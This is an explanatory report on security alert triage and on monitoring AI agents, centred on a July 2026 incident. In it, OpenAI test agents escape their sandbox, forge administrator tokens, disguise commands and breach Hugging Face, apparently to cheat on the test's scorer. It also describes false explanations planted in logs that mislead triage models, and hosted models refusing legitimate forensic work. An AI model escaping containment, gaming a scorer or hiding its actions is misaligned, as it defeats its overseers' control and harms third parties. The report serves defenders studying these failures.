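Some settings affect the number of alerts as much as the threshold does. In the same simulation, lengthening the half-life of an account's risk score from 1 hour to 24 hours raised false positives from 9.7 to 120 a day.

### Grouping and suppressing alerts

When a researcher copies 800 gigabytes to her laptop, separate detectors may flag the volume, the number of files, the new destination and the late hour. An analyst should see one case with four pieces of evidence. Security teams commonly group all alerts about one person or machine that occur within a 24-hour period.

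When several people share an account, grouping alerts by account can put one researcher's harmless test and another's theft in the same case. An analyst who finds the test may then close the case without noticing the theft. SIEMs can reduce this risk by reopening a case when they add a new kind of alert to it.

Suppression stops alerts on activity that the SOC has already explained, such as a backup job that reads the weights every night:

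```
SUPPRESS  "large read from the weights bucket"
WHEN      account = nightly-backup
AND       the request comes from the backup cluster
AND       destination = backup bucket
AND       volume is less than 3 TB
OWNER     storage team
EXPIRES   31 January 2027
```

If an intruder steals the backup job's credentials and sends the weights somewhere else, the alert still fires because the destination doesn't match the exception. An exception based on the account alone would have suppressed the alert. The expiry date forces someone to check that the job still exists. Without it, the company might retire the backup system and leave behind an account that can read the weights without raising an alert.

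In the simulation, exceptions for known behaviour removed almost 99% of the correlation rules' false positives, but also cut the share of attacks found from 69% to 60%.

Sometimes a SOC can't safely add an exception to a rule. An analyst interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) described a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, so every sale triggered an alarm for a database attack. The SOC couldn't turn the alarm off, even though the rule was poor.

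### Estimating what the detector misses

A backtest shows little about missed attacks, because old logs contain few known attacks. Staging attacks partly makes up for this. If the SOC stages 20 thefts and the detector catches 16, the estimated detection rate is 80%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. Some of the staged thefts should use methods that nobody had in mind during tuning, since tuned rules catch far fewer attacks of new types.

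A random sample of unflagged events is unlikely to include a rare attack, so it is more efficient to sample heavily just below the threshold. If 2,000 events a week fall in that range, and analysts check 200 of them and find two that deserved an alert, about 20 such events probably went unflagged that week. This method can't find a theft with a very low score, which only a staged attack is likely to reveal.

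### What analysts count as a false positive

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 in seven SOCs. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives and two disagreed. One practitioner estimated that there was a real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, while another estimated 50 legitimate alerts in 200.

The 99% false-positive figure in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper came from one analyst describing his SOC's alarms. *CORTEX*, a 2025 paper on triage by language models, cites it as an empirical false-positive rate approaching 99%, alongside industry estimates of 40–45%. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the alarms behind the 99% were "benign triggers", meaning that the rule detected what it was written to detect but the activity was legitimate. For example, a rule may flag an outdated version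 of Java that the company has decided to keep.

If a rule matches the wrong thing, an engineer needs to rewrite it, but if it matches legitimate activity, the SOC needs better information about the company. One analyst described a surge in an unusual kind of network traffic, caused by a new security tool that nobody had told the SOC about.

Not everyone thinks false positives are the main problem. In *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) found that the practitioners they interviewed didn't consider them a major issue, and that managers and analysts disagreed about what the major issues were. The disagreement over false positives may partly come from how people define them, since an analyst who counts a benign trigger as a correct alert will report fewer false positives.

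Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, tested how well analysts judge alerts. Twelve analysts at one European SOC looked at six cases from their own systems, decided whether each was a real problem and explained why. They made the right decision 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. Neither experience nor confidence predicted who would explain a case correctly.

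This is a small study at a single SOC, but the result matters because tuning depends on the reasons analysts write down. If an analyst correctly closes an alert as harmless but blames the wrong program, an engineer may write an exception for that program. The false positives would then continue, and the SOC would stop watching something it should watch.

### What SOCs use language models for

Language models can read an alert, search for related records and explain a verdict in plain language, but so far analysts seem to use them mostly for smaller jobs. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes a field study of 45 analysts at one organisation, who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. The largest share of queries, 31%, were about understanding or writing commands, and 22% were about writing and editing text.

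Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations. Most welcomed language models for repetitive work such as reports, but rejected them for core decisions such as detecting and analysing attacks. As the practitioners delegated more work to models, their main worry shifted from false positives to people missing attacks because they relied too much on a model. All 25 had used language models, so their views don't simply reflect unfamiliarity.

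*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which incident summaries written by a model alone often left out critical details or added errors. Summaries that analysts wrote with the model took less effort and were easier to read.

### Anthropic's CLUE

The most detailed public account of triage at an AI lab is *How Anthropic's cybersecurity team built a threat detection platform with Claude Code*, which Anthropic published on 12 May 2026. It describes CLUE (Claude Looks Up Evidence), an internal system in which Claude triages every alert before an analyst sees it.

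For each alert, Claude looks for context in Slack messages, internal documents, code repositories and data warehouses. If a server suddenly restarts, for example, Claude can check whether the server's team discussed maintenance on Slack. It then labels the alert as a false positive, a true positive, malicious or expected behaviour, and adds a confidence score.

Analysts can also ask CLUE a question, such as which logins to a system failed in the past day. One instance of Claude plans the work and starts others that search the logs in parallel. An investigation takes three or four minutes. In one demonstration, CLUE checked whether, over two months, three contractors had opened documents they shouldn't have. Jackie Bow, the technical lead of the team that built it, said this would normally take at least half a day.

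Anthropic reports these results:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| False positives before CLUE | About one in three alerts |
| False positives with CLUE | 7% |
| Log queries in 30 days | About 12,000 |
| Tool calls in 30 days | About 27,000 |
| Estimated manual work saved in 30 days | 1,870 hours |

The drop to 7% is hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't explain how it counts alerts that Claude labels "expected behaviour", or whether the 7% refers to all alerts or only to those that reach analysts. Suppose that 100 of 300 alerts used to count as false positives. If Claude labels 79 of those as expected behaviour and Anthropic counts only the other 21 as false positives, the rate falls from 33% to 7% although the alerts are the same. The earlier rate of one in three was already very low for a SOC, which suggests that Anthropic didn't count most benign triggers as false positives.

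The alerts also changed. Before CLUE, the team had no time for low-confidence signals, and now CLUE examines thousands of them. That is probably a benefit, but it makes comparing the two rates less meaningful.

The estimate of time saved is also hard to interpret. CLUE averages 25 tool calls per session, so 27,000 calls correspond to about 1,080 sessions, or 36 a day. Dividing 1,870 hours by 1,080 gives about 1 hour and 45 minutes of manual work saved per session. But Anthropic also says an analyst could not reasonably make so many searches by hand, so the estimate includes some hours that nobody would have worked.

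Neither figure measures how often CLUE dismisses a real attack. Anthropic acknowledges that accuracy is harder to measure than speed. Its team reviews CLUE's labels and tracks disagreements, but is still working out how often Claude catches something analysts would have missed, and how often analysts catch something Claude would have missed. CLUE keeps a transcript of every investigation, so Anthropic could ask analysts to label a random sample of alerts without seeing Claude's labels, then compare the two sets. It could also stage attacks, as Google did to test Facade.

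### How often language models dismiss real attacks

Independent tests give error rates, but none of them tested CLUE. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded logs through a SIEM, which produced 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to a staged attack. A language model received one alert at a time, chose which searches to run, and either dismissed the alert or passed it to an analyst.

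Tsegai and colleagues tried five ways of organising the investigation, all with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The simplest, with up to three searches and a single decision, worked best but still dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The worst, in which the model wrote questions to check its own answer, dismissed 70.2%.

The transcripts suggest this happened because the model tended to treat an empty search result as evidence that the alert was harmless, although it may have searched for the wrong thing. With one method, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when all its searches came back empty, compared with 30.3% when at least one found something. Asking the model to review its own decisions also made it less accurate. In one method, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 correct ones.

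Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that separates these jobs. One instance of the model investigates and proposes a verdict, another challenges that verdict, and a third decides. The third may dismiss an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity was harmless or if the search was thorough enough. The system dismissed only 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. *CORTEX* (2025) also reports better investigations and far fewer false positives when several agents share the work.

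The 3.1% is probably too optimistic for a lab. Tsegai and colleagues designed the new system after studying failures on the same alerts they tested it on. The attack alerts were also unusually easy to tell from the harmless ones, because 220 of the 225 came from two rules about web-server errors that no harmless alert in the sample had triggered. A single instruction to pass on every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attacks with no false positives.

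Other studies show that results depend heavily on the set-up. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 judged 98% of 100 alerts correctly, but half of those alerts were attacks, a far higher share than in a real SOC. On a set of 35 alerts it was right 97.1% of the time, but its one mistake was to dismiss one of the five attacks. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026), models that received only the alert and a short overview labelled every malicious case benign. With a workflow that let it request more information, GPT-5-mini recognised all the malicious cases but labelled the harmless ones "uncertain", which would leave them for an analyst.

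*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* measures whole attacks instead of single alerts. This is the better measure, because an attack that triggers three alerts can survive the dismissal of two. The detectors had found 39 attacks. When a model then triaged the alerts, false positives fell from about 33 a day to three, but some attacks no longer had any open alert:

| Model | Attacks lost | False positives a day |
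|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 39 | 32.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 17 of 39 (44%) | 2.7 |
| Gemini 4 | 12 of 39 (31%) | 3.3 |

A team that looked only at the last column would consider this a great success.

The best remedy in that study was to limit which alerts the model could close. High-risk alerts went straight to analysts, and the model could close others only if it was at least 90% confident. This reduced the number of real attacks the model dismissed, but not to zero. In three simulated periods, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts whatever the model decided. Gemini 4 dismissed none of the other 25, but it dismissed four attacks in three later periods.

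Training can make the problem worse if it rewards the wrong thing. The same study trained a small model with a reward of 1 point for closing a false positive and 0 for passing it on. For a real attack, the model lost 1 point for closing the alert and gained 0.5 for passing it on. If p is the probability of an attack, closing the alert pays when:

(1 − p) − p > 0.5p, or p < 0.4

The reward favoured closing an alert that had a 39% chance of being an attack, though any SOC would treat such an alert as urgent. The trained models closed 43% to 86% of alerts from attack types they had not seen, up from 36% before this training. The study describes the reward as a likely explanation for the increase but couldn't confirm it.

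Analysts can also recheck some of the alerts that a model closes. If the model closes 200 a day and analysts recheck 20 at random, they have a 10% chance of rechecking any given alert that was wrongly closed. If an attack triggers five alerts and the model closes them all, the chance that analysts recheck at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

### Log text that an attacker wrote

Logs contain text that the person under investigation may have written, such as file names, commands, the name of the requesting program or a stated reason for access. A language model that reads this text may treat it as true, whereas a correlation rule only compares it with a pattern.

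*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* tested two kinds of misleading text. Direct instructions to the model rarely worked, changing the verdict on one case with flash-lite and on none with Gemini 4. Plausible but false explanations for the activity worked better. After one attempt, they led flash-lite to close 22% of the attacks it would otherwise have kept open, and Gemini 4 to close 17%. With repeated attempts, flash-lite's share rose to 56%, while Gemini 4's didn't increase. The simulated attacker saw each verdict before trying again, which a real attacker rarely could, so the single-attempt figures are probably more realistic.

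The model needs to check any explanation it finds in the logs against a system that the attacker can't change. If a log entry mentions an approved repair, for example, the ticket system should contain an approval from someone else. Telling the model to treat log fields as data rather than instructions isn't enough, because a false explanation can still mislead it.

Insiders make alerts harder to triage. A system such as CLUE, which searches Slack for context, may find a message explaining a large transfer that the insider posted the day before making it. An honest employee could have written the same message, so the model should give little weight to an explanation that comes only from the person under investigation.

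### Different verdicts on the same alert

A language model may investigate the same alert differently on different days. Anthropic treats this as an advantage of CLUE, because a second investigation sometimes finds something the first missed. Its team is experimenting with running several strategies in parallel and comparing the results.

In the data from Tsegai and colleagues, at least one of the five methods caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts (88%), but only 32 were caught by all five. If the SOC sent an alert to an analyst whenever any of the five flagged it, it would also send 143 harmless alerts. Analysts would read 27% of all alerts, and more than half of those would be related to the attack. By contrast, a majority vote among three investigations dismissed 54.2% of the attack alerts, more than the simplest method did on its own.

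Running more investigations helps less than it would if the methods' errors were independent, because they tend to make the same mistakes. The five methods dismissed about 54% of the attack alerts on average. With independent errors, all five would have dismissed the same alert at most about 4% of the time (0.54⁵), but they did so 12% of the time.

Varying verdicts also make testing harder. If a model dismisses a certain kind of theft in 30% of investigations, a test that stages one theft and investigates it once has a 70% chance of missing the problem. Investigating the same theft ten times would reveal the problem 97% of the time. The SOC should record which version of the model and instructions produced each verdict, so that it can repeat the tests when either changes.

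## What AI agents change, and the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Language models can triage alerts, but as agents they also produce activity that a SOC has to watch. An agent is a model that carries out a task by running commands, opening files and calling other programs. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. A lab with 2,000 staff and that many agents would have 15 agents per employee.

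Much of the public evidence on monitoring agents comes from one failure. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known software flaws. They escaped their isolated environment through flaws in Artifactory, an internal server for software packages, and broke into Hugging Face using exposed credentials and flaws in how it processed datasets.

### Why agents upset baselines

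Agents can work at any hour, so a time-of-day baseline is little help in detecting unusual behaviour by them. One developer can start 40 agents in a minute, and they may all use the developer's own credentials. Their work also changes daily, for example from fixing failing tests on Monday to cleaning a large dataset on Tuesday.

Take a developer who used to read 12 gigabytes a day, with a MAD of 3. After the developer starts to use agents, the account reads 12, 15, 90, 140, 212, 300 and 420 gigabytes on seven days. The median is now 140 and the MAD is 125. If a thief takes 300 gigabytes through the account on an otherwise typical day, the score is:

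0.6745 × (440 − 140) / 125 ≈ 1.6

Against the old baseline, an extra 300 gigabytes would have scored 67.

Shared credentials are worse, because analysts can't tell from the SIEM which developer to ask. In its technical report of 26 August 2026, OpenAI explains that many research jobs used the same credential for the package server, so requests from different agents could appear under one account. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new jobs on 5 and 6 July. Three days later, agents obtained anonymous access tokens that were valid for a year.

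### Identities, owners and baselines for each task

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends short-lived credentials, minimal access rights and monitoring of machine identities. To make such monitoring useful, a lab can give each agent its own identity and attach the same few labels to every record of its work. Labs publish little about how they do this, so the values here are invented:

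| Label | Value | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | agent-58213 | Separating this agent's actions from the developer's and from other agents' |
| Human owner | mlopez | Finding someone who can explain the work or stop it |
| Run identifier | run-0417 | Joining all records of one piece of work |
| Parent run | run-0402 | Finding the agent that started this one |
| Task type | Fix a failing test | Choosing the right baseline |
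| Model version | research-7b | Finding other runs of the same model |

The platform that starts the agent has to write these labels, because an agent could supply false ones. Flow logs have no field for them, so the SIEM still has to look up the run in the job scheduler's records.

With these labels, the SIEM can compare a run with earlier runs of the same task. Suppose agents that fix a failing test read a median of 1.2 gigabytes, with a MAD of 0.3. A run that reads 9 gigabytes scores 17.5, regardless of the time of day or how many other agents the developer has started. A new type of task has no earlier runs, so the lab has to start with fixed limits, such as a list of the systems the task may access.

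The difficulty of a task also helps to show which runs need watching. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and some may be impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised on the package server. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved before. A SOC with limited time could start with agents that have worked on a task for hours without making progress.

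Separate identities help only while agents can't forge them. On 13 July, agents stole the key that the package server used to sign its login tokens and made an administrator token that the server accepted. A log of its use would show a valid identity that nobody had issued. One rule could catch this:

```
WHEN   a service accepts a login token
AND    the issuer has no record of creating it
ALERT
```

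Agents may also tamper with the record of their own work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents disguised some of their commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use. The two statements may refer to different records, but a SOC should still check transcripts against flow logs, which are much harder to alter from inside a sandbox.

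### Eight weeks of signals at OpenAI

From 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. According to METR, about 1,200 of them used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Schneier (2026) reports in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face inferred the agents were trying to cheat on the test. METR has a slightly different interpretation, that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked.

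OpenAI had several chances to notice before then:

| Date | Signal | Who knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team | OpenAI's report doesn't say |
| 27 June | Alert on a port sweep, a search of the network for open connections | Responders and on-call staff | Let the test run continue |
| 5 July | Alert after the package server failed | Incident responders | Took the server offline and rebuilt it |
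| 19 July | Alert on unusual identity-related requests | Incident responders | Stopped the tests five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Responders, then Hugging Face | Linked the two cases and began containment |

OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

The May sighting of models escaping is the least well explained. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw the escapes in late May and let the evaluation continue. OpenAI's technical report says the decision to let a run continue was made on 27 June, a month later. It doesn't identify the team that saw the first escapes or the people it told.

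One likely reason for the silence is that the team treated the escape as a training problem. OpenAI says models commonly find unintended ways to score well on tests. Researchers who see this may fix the test and move on, while a SOC would treat the same act by an employee as an intrusion. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it at first understood the July attack mainly as a security issue, and only later as a problem with how its models behave. If neither the researchers nor the security staff thought the other group needed to know, each lacked information the other had.

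On 27 June the monitoring tool detected the port sweep. The responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the run's agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice to let the run continue. An agent taking a hacking test is supposed to attack something, so the port sweep may have looked like a normal part of the test. But knowing which run caused the alert didn't establish whether the sweep was allowed.

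Agents had also created two administrator accounts on the package server the evening before. OpenAI's report suggests that responders found evidence of this only on 5 July, when agents had been running their own code on the server for six days. A list of recently created administrators might have changed the advice.

Stopping that one run would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from later runs that used a different flaw. A report to senior staff might have prevented it, if it had led them to hold off on such tests until they understood what the agents were doing.

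In early July, the responders dealt thoroughly with the software problem. They revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the vulnerable functions and told the server's developer, JFrog, about the flaw. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response didn't know about the message board at the time and didn't understand what the communication between agents meant. They apparently hadn't heard what on-call staff had learned in June. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Agents reached an outside website at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online.

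OpenAI describes no further alert until 19 July. In between, its agents spent more than two days inside Hugging Face. On 9 July, the network controls had blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, shortly before it found a way round them. The blocked attempt could have been a useful signal, especially because the test was supposed to be isolated.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. Nobody seems to have connected the announcement with the agents that had attacked the package server two weeks earlier.

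At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged strange requests by accounts linked to the package server, where agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. This alert didn't concern Hugging Face either. Responders began to stop the tests at 17:37. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors.

The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account where agents had stored files. When they warned Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of those credentials and found the address of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. OpenAI discovered its part in the attack while investigating something else. If the two companies had compared addresses on 17 July, they might have made the connection three days earlier.

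### How Hugging Face detected the attack

Hugging Face's two accounts of how it detected the compromise seem to disagree. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits software that uses a language model to triage security telemetry, and says that "the correlation of those signals" flagged the compromise.

On 27 July Hugging Face published a much longer technical timeline. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that the SIEM and the software monitoring running programs both produced signals, but their severity wasn't raised as it should have been, so the signals weren't connected while the attack was running.

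That last claim is probably too strong. According to noze's own summary, the agents' final action came on 13 July at 14:14 UTC, after the security team had cut their network access, so the team must have recognised the attack while it was still going on. The two accounts are consistent if correlation did expose the agents, but late. The 16 July statement would then describe how the agents were detected, and the timeline would explain why detection took so long.

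The delay could have been up to about 58 hours, counting from 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, when a secret first leaked from a Hugging Face server. In its first statement, Hugging Face promised that a high-severity signal would now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend cover had been a weakness.

The attack was hard to piece together partly because most of it failed. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, quotes the company's description of thousands of weak signals across several systems, with the successful path hidden among the failed attempts. On 11 July the agents averaged one recorded action every 11 seconds. Risk-based alerting suits such an attack better than a rule that looks for a fixed sequence of events. But the SIEM would still have had to link the signals to one attacker, which is harder when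 agents work from many short-lived sandboxes, as these did.

They also sent their commands through public websites, including Hugging Face itself. A filter for known malicious domains would not have stopped that traffic, because the domains had good reputations.

### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took from 9 to 13 July, and sorted them into about 6,280 groups. Not every action was a missed chance for Hugging Face's SIEM to detect the agents. According to noze's daily figures, 28% of the actions took place on 9 and 10 July, before any Hugging Face server had leaked a secret. Many of these were steps in the agents' escape from OpenAI.

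Hugging Face also had some of the agents' own logs, which most victims don't. The agents ran much of the attack from a sandbox on another provider's servers, and Hugging Face retrieved the logs from there while stopping them. It then matched them with records from its own servers and API, according to the passages that skybrian quotes. A company with only its own SIEM would have had a much less complete record of the failed attempts.

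Investigators also had to decode the logs, because the agents had compressed the stolen data, split it into pieces and scrambled them with a key. A simple search of the logs found only 25% of the stolen secrets, and investigators recovered the rest after reproducing the key. If they had stopped at the first search, they could have left the other exposed credentials in use.

Flow logs settled another question. They ruled out bulk copying of an internal database that the agents had read.

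### The hosted models that refused to help

It was impractical to review 17,600 actions by hand, so Hugging Face used language models. It first tried leading models from commercial providers, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. noze names Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable as the models that refused.

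Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights from the Chinese company Z.AI, and ran it on its own servers. Hugging Face says this let it do in hours what would usually take days. Running the model itself also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs outside its systems.

It advised choosing and testing a self-hosted model before an incident, but didn't conclude that providers should remove the filters. Anyone can claim to be investigating an attack, so a filter that accepted the claim would also help attackers. Preparing a self-hosted model matters even for a SOC whose usual model triages alerts well, because an ordinary alert may contain nothing that a filter blocks, while a serious attack contains a lot that it does. A lab with its own models, such as Anthropic with CLUE, can presumably arrange an exception for its investigators.

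A self-hosted model needs expensive hardware and someone to maintain it. An intruder may be able to reach hardware on the network under attack, so running the model in a separate environment is safer.

### What OpenAI promised and what it has reported since

By 18 August, OpenAI had reduced permanent access rights, removed some shared services and begun to improve how it collects security logs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The technical report published a week later also lists sensors on servers, decoys, software to halt tests across the company, and written rules on who can stop them.

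OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, the teams on call are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing when in doubt is the most important change, because in June staff needed a reason to stop a run.

If that rule had applied to the alert of 19 July, responders would have paused the tests by about 13:03, before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43.

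OpenAI was also working on a way to stop tests automatically if nobody answers a page. Both measures make false positives more disruptive. If a lab ran 30,000 agents a day and one in 10,000 set off a false page, there would be three possible pauses a day. The monitoring itself adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

The behaviour monitors work in layers. Lightweight classifiers first look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. A language model then reviews the agent's recent reasoning and commands, and an investigating agent reconstructs the case. For sensitive work, another automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other telemetry before deciding whether to alert a person, as Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) explains. The comparison with network logs is probably the most useful part for a SOC, because a false explanation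 in a transcript can't change the logs.

OpenAI also sends the language-model reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the classifiers don't flag. If an escape produced 50 separate pieces of unflagged traffic, the reviewer would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one, though it would still have to recognise it as part of an escape. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the most advanced training runs and all internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the classifiers and go straight to the reviewer.

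OpenAI says it has expanded its monitoring since August. On 29 October the company said it monitored every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that by 18 November OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses that involve tools. That would close a serious gap, since the July attack began in evaluations where the behaviour monitors weren't switched on.

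The best evidence that the changes work is a real escape in September. During a training run, a model used DNS lookups, the requests that turn website names into addresses, to reach the internet from an isolated environment. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. Containment had failed again, but this time the alert led OpenAI to pause its most advanced training for 11 days.

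OpenAI also replayed the July incident with its new monitors running. They raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. It's unclear which escape OpenAI counted as the first. In its list of events, agents reached an outside website about 76 hours before the first Hugging Face server leaked its secrets, so OpenAI may have counted from a later escape on 9 July.

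Diario TI points out that nobody has published an independent check of the replay. METR didn't review OpenAI's investigation process or its planned repairs, so outsiders have to rely on the company's own account of most of these changes. A replay can test only whether an alert would have arrived, and in June on-call staff received an alert but let the run continue.
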